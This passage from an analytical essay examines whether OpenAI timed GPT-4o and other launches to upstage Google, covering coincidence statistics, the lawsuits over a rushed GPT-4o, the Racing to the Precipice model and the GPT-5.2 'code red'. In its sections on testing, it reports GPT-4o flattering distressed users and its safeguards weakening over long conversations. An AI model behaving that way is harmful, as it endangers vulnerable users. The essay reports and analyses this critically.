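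The model is too simple because real launches are not random. Companies avoid holidays and prefer the middle of the week. Nine of the ten streams that OpenAI lists from June 2025 to July 2026 fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Shared habits like these make clashes more likely even when nobody intends one. The effect is small for I/O. If OpenAI launched only on those three days, the 21% would rise to only about 23%, because Google's keynote is usually on a Tuesday and OpenAI could not launch on the Monday before it.

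OpenAI launched GPT-4o on such a Monday. Of the ten later streams, only the one for DevDay fell on a Monday. This slightly favours the insiders' account, since a company following its usual routine would more likely have chosen another day.

### Remembered hits and moving windows

These calculations assume that someone fixed the rules before looking at the dates. Nobody did, and two biases follow from that.

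First, people remember the launches that clashed and forget the ones that didn't. The GPT-4o clash comes up in almost every discussion of the subject, while OpenAI's quiet week during I/O 2026 gets little attention. Even some real coincidences go unnoticed. The Algorithmic Bridge mentions that Google and OpenAI once launched a memory feature on the same day, and that "no one talks about Google's". A fair test of the claim would need a list of all the launches that clashed with nothing, which accusers don't keep.

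The second bias comes from choosing the window, and what counts as a launch, after the fact. Google released Gemini 3 on Tuesday 18 November 2025. That day Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI "didn't manage to steal its thunder this time", a rare case of a reporter noting a miss. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. Smith (2025), in *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained*, pointed out that GPT-5.1 had come out less than a week before Gemini 3. Gemini 3 is therefore a miss if only the same day counts, a hit if the next day also counts, and two hits if the window extends a week in each direction.

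Accusers can shift their choice of event in the same way. There was no clash at I/O 2026, but they could point to Cloud Next instead. On the starting assumption of 20 OpenAI launches a year, the chance that two or more fall in the four days from the eve of Cloud Next to its close is only about 4%. But an accuser could also have picked another conference, a phone launch or a big model release. If ten Google occasions a year would have served equally well, the chance that at least one coincides with two or more OpenAI launches by luck is about a third.

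The count also depends on how broadly a launch is defined. OpenAI announced the Singapore programme on the day of the 2026 I/O keynote, and including it would extend the supposed run of clashes to three years in a row. With 100 pieces of news a year, at least one would fall on the day of the keynote by chance about a third of the time.

A prediction made in advance would avoid both problems. Someone could predict that OpenAI will release a new model within a working day of the next I/O keynote, and count only that as a success. If OpenAI releases twelve models a year, this would happen by chance about 13% of the time, so one success would mean little, but three in a row would be very unlikely by chance.

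## How the claim is used in lawsuits and in arguments about an AI race

Since August 2025, people suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT have alleged that the company moved up the launch of GPT-4o because of Google. Press reports on GPT-4o's testing had left open whether OpenAI had moved the date up. Proof that it had would settle the most important question about the launch, but the complaints cite none.

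### The allegation in Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Paragraph 96 of their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman learned in spring 2024 that Google would unveil a new Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year, but that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May.

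They give no source for this. In the next paragraph they allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, "according to reports", but they don't name the reports. They mention Karen Hao's book on OpenAI elsewhere, but only as an example of a copyrighted text that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce.

The lawyers allege that OpenAI had planned to launch later in the year and that Altman personally changed the date, neither of which the Washington Post or *Fortune* reported. They also allege that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time, whereas *Fortune*'s source said that Murati refused them. Both accounts could be true if Altman had set a date that Murati could not move.

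### From one complaint to the next

Other plaintiffs soon made the same allegation, with small changes:

- November 2025: Tech Justice Law Project (2025), an organisation that brings cases against technology companies, announced seven suits that it had filed with the Social Media Victims Law Center. It said that OpenAI had cut months of testing to a week "to beat Google's Gemini to market". Taken literally this is wrong, because Gemini was already on the market.
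- December 2025: Lawyers for one of those seven plaintiffs, in the *FINAL J. Irwin AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), again accused Altman of an intentional decision to curtail safety testing.
- 1 June 2026: The Florida Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint* (2026), alleged that OpenAI learned of Google's plans in "early 2024" and moved its launch to the day before.
- June 2026: Kristie Carrier's lawyers, in their *Complaint*, added that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o for after "rigorous safety testing", and that Altman scrapped this plan "to steal the spotlight". In the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers blamed the rush more generally on competition from other AI companies.

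Florida's complaint has more than 120 footnotes, but none supports the sentence about the launch date. The office alleges everything except OpenAI's and Altman's public statements "upon information and belief", meaning it believes these things but doesn't know them first-hand. This is normal, since a complaint sets out what a plaintiff hopes to prove and the evidence comes later. Florida's source for the quotation about the launch party is a 2024 Futurism article published the day after the Post's report.

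Carrier's lawyers also cite sources for many of their claims but not for this one. They quote Murati's 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's case against Altman, in which she said that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. They quote nothing from her about Google's date, although *Fortune* reported that she had refused to move the launch.

As part of their evidence on testing, they present a tester's remark about o3 as a comment on GPT-4o, an earlier model. The tester called the cut in testing time "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". The Financial Times published the remark in April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o came out.

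The allegation is less prominent in the newer state cases. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states accuse the company of "hurtling from one model release to the next" with too little testing. Neither that article nor Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) mentions Google's conference, so the launch date is probably at most a small part of those suits. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

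The story appears in half a dozen court documents, but the parties probably took it from each other rather than each checking it. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center worked on both the November suits and Carrier's. Carrier's account of the date closely follows the Raines', and Florida cites one of the November complaints on other points. News outlets then repeat the allegation, as Fox Business did in *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. This repetition adds no independent evidence to what a handful of anonymous insiders told reporters in 2024.

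The lawsuits could still produce new evidence, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents before a trial. A launch calendar from March or April 2024 would show whether OpenAI had planned a later release.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the cases

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said in the filing that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It argued that the family's claims were barred by Section 230, an American law that largely shields online platforms from lawsuits.

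OpenAI's public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), does not discuss the launch date or the testing. The company's most direct answer about Google is still its 2024 denial to *Fortune*, in which it said that only internal safety and readiness processes determine its release timelines.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The two sides' claims are at least partly compatible, because a model can pass every mental-health test its maker runs and still be unsafe if the tests are too easy or of the wrong kind.

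By October 2026, courts had combined many of the private suits into one coordinated California proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix reported that Tech Justice Law expected its newest cases to join that proceeding. The state cases are going ahead separately. No court appears to have ruled on why OpenAI chose 13 May.

### The race argument

People who worry about competition between AI companies draw a broader lesson from GPT-4o. Their argument has four steps:

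1. A rival's date set OpenAI's deadline.
2. The deadline shortened safety testing.
3. The shorter testing let a flaw through.
4. Competition will do the same to more dangerous models.

Insiders' accounts support the claim that OpenAI timed its launch around Google's date, and they more strongly support the claim that testing was short. The plaintiffs allege that the testers would otherwise have had "months," but nobody has shown how much time they would have had.

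The claim that a flaw got through because of the rush is much weaker.

### Would longer testing have found the flaw?

The plaintiffs allege, roughly, that GPT-4o flattered users in distress and that its safeguards weakened over long conversations. OpenAI conceded the second point in August 2025, when it wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

The tests that OpenAI squeezed into about a week were the Preparedness Framework's tests for catastrophic risks. They were not designed to measure how GPT-4o treats a distressed person after several hundred messages. OpenAI would have learned more about catastrophic risks from another month of these tests, but probably little about how the model treats such a person.

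OpenAI also tested whether its models refuse harmful requests, but the Raines' own lawyers give a reason to doubt that more time would have helped there. They infer from the company's safety report on GPT-5 that it had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, each asking one harmful question with no follow-up. GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in that kind of test, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it over several rounds of conversation. OpenAI needed a different test, because more weeks of a test the model always passed would not have exposed the flaw.

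With more time, someone might have invented a test for the problem. Carrier's lawyers cite a tester of GPT-4, an earlier model, who said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. People exploring a model freely can find problems that no standard test covers. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o mentions early testers whose language suggested an emotional bond with the model. The company listed this as a subject for further study, so it had noticed a hint of the problem but did not treat it as a reason to hold the model back.

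The dates are also a problem, because testing in May 2024 could not have caught a flaw that OpenAI introduced the following spring. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after the launch, and the version people used in 2025 was not the one it had tested. Carrier's lawyers say ChatGPT's replies were appropriate through 2024 and blame later updates for the change. Florida dates the feature it calls "sycophancy" to 2025. The 73.5% may not describe the launch version either.

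In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model especially flattering, within days of releasing it. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because its other results looked good. Google held no conference that week, so OpenAI seems to have been capable of making this mistake without a rival's deadline.

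The plaintiffs also offer explanations other than haste. They allege that OpenAI deliberately built GPT-4o to keep people talking. If so, extra weeks of testing would have shown the model working as intended. The Raines' lawyers also leave open the possibility that OpenAI found the weakness during the shortened testing and released the model anyway. Lawyers are allowed to plead alternative explanations, but only some of these support the race argument.

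The same lawyers also say the deadline forced OpenAI to rush the Model Spec, its written rules for how ChatGPT should behave, and that the rules came out contradictory. ChatGPT had to provide crisis resources to people who asked about self-harm, but also to "assume best intentions". This claim is more plausible than the one about testing, since hurried people do write contradictory rules. But the lawyers cite no evidence that the launch date caused the contradiction, and they also describe the new rules as a deliberate move to increase engagement.

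### A race to build AI and a contest for a news cycle

The prediction about more dangerous models also has theoretical support, so it does not depend on GPT-4o. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives reasons to expect competition to erode safety, using a mathematical model of teams trying to be first to build a very powerful AI.

Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets nothing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

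Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It gains by doing so if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance rises to 90%.

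Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals can also raise it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to take fewer safety precautions.

Upstaging a conference differs from the race in this model. The model's prize is enormous and can be won only once, while companies compete for headlines every few weeks. A company can also win headlines with a demonstration, without the finished AI needed to win the race. Finally, the pressure in the model comes from how close the rival is, but Google's conference would have been a tempting target even if Google had been years behind.

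The contest for headlines looks worse than the race in the model in one respect. Teams in the model are careful partly because a disaster would ruin them too. The harm from a poorly tested chatbot falls mostly on its users, so a company has less reason to be careful unless customers, courts or regulators penalize it.

### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

OpenAI's behaviour in December 2025 fits the model better than the GPT-4o launch does. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and it beat OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks. In early December, Altman reportedly declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later that month but moved the date forward. OpenAI launched it on 11 December.

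Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said that the model had been in the works for months and that the code red was not why it came out that week. If The Verge was right, though, OpenAI sped up an existing plan, whereas the reporting on GPT-4o mentions no earlier plan. Gemini 3 had been out for more than three weeks by then, so OpenAI had no launch date to beat. It was responding to what Google's model could do, after losing what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would call its lead.

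The reports on GPT-5.2 did not identify any safety test that OpenAI skipped, so the case supports the claim that competition speeds up releases more than the claim that it makes them dangerous. OpenAI's own rules are better evidence of danger, because they make its safety standards depend partly on what rivals do. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would announce the change.

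For people worried about a race, this matters more than launch timing. A ban on scheduling announcements near Google's would not have affected GPT-5.2. Some of the states that sued in October 2026 address that worry more directly. According to Xinhua, they want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values.

### Publicity that costs no safety

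Timing publicity to a rival's event need not reduce safety if the company only gives a demonstration, as OpenAI did with Sora and GPT-4o's voice. If a company delays a finished model to coincide with the event, it gains a few days for testing.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats every clash as a safety problem. It is less convincing for the text version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on the day of the demonstration. OpenAI had already invited staff to a party and announced a livestream, which would have made it embarrassing to postpone. A company can avoid this by promising only a demonstration on the chosen day and setting the release date once the safety results are in.
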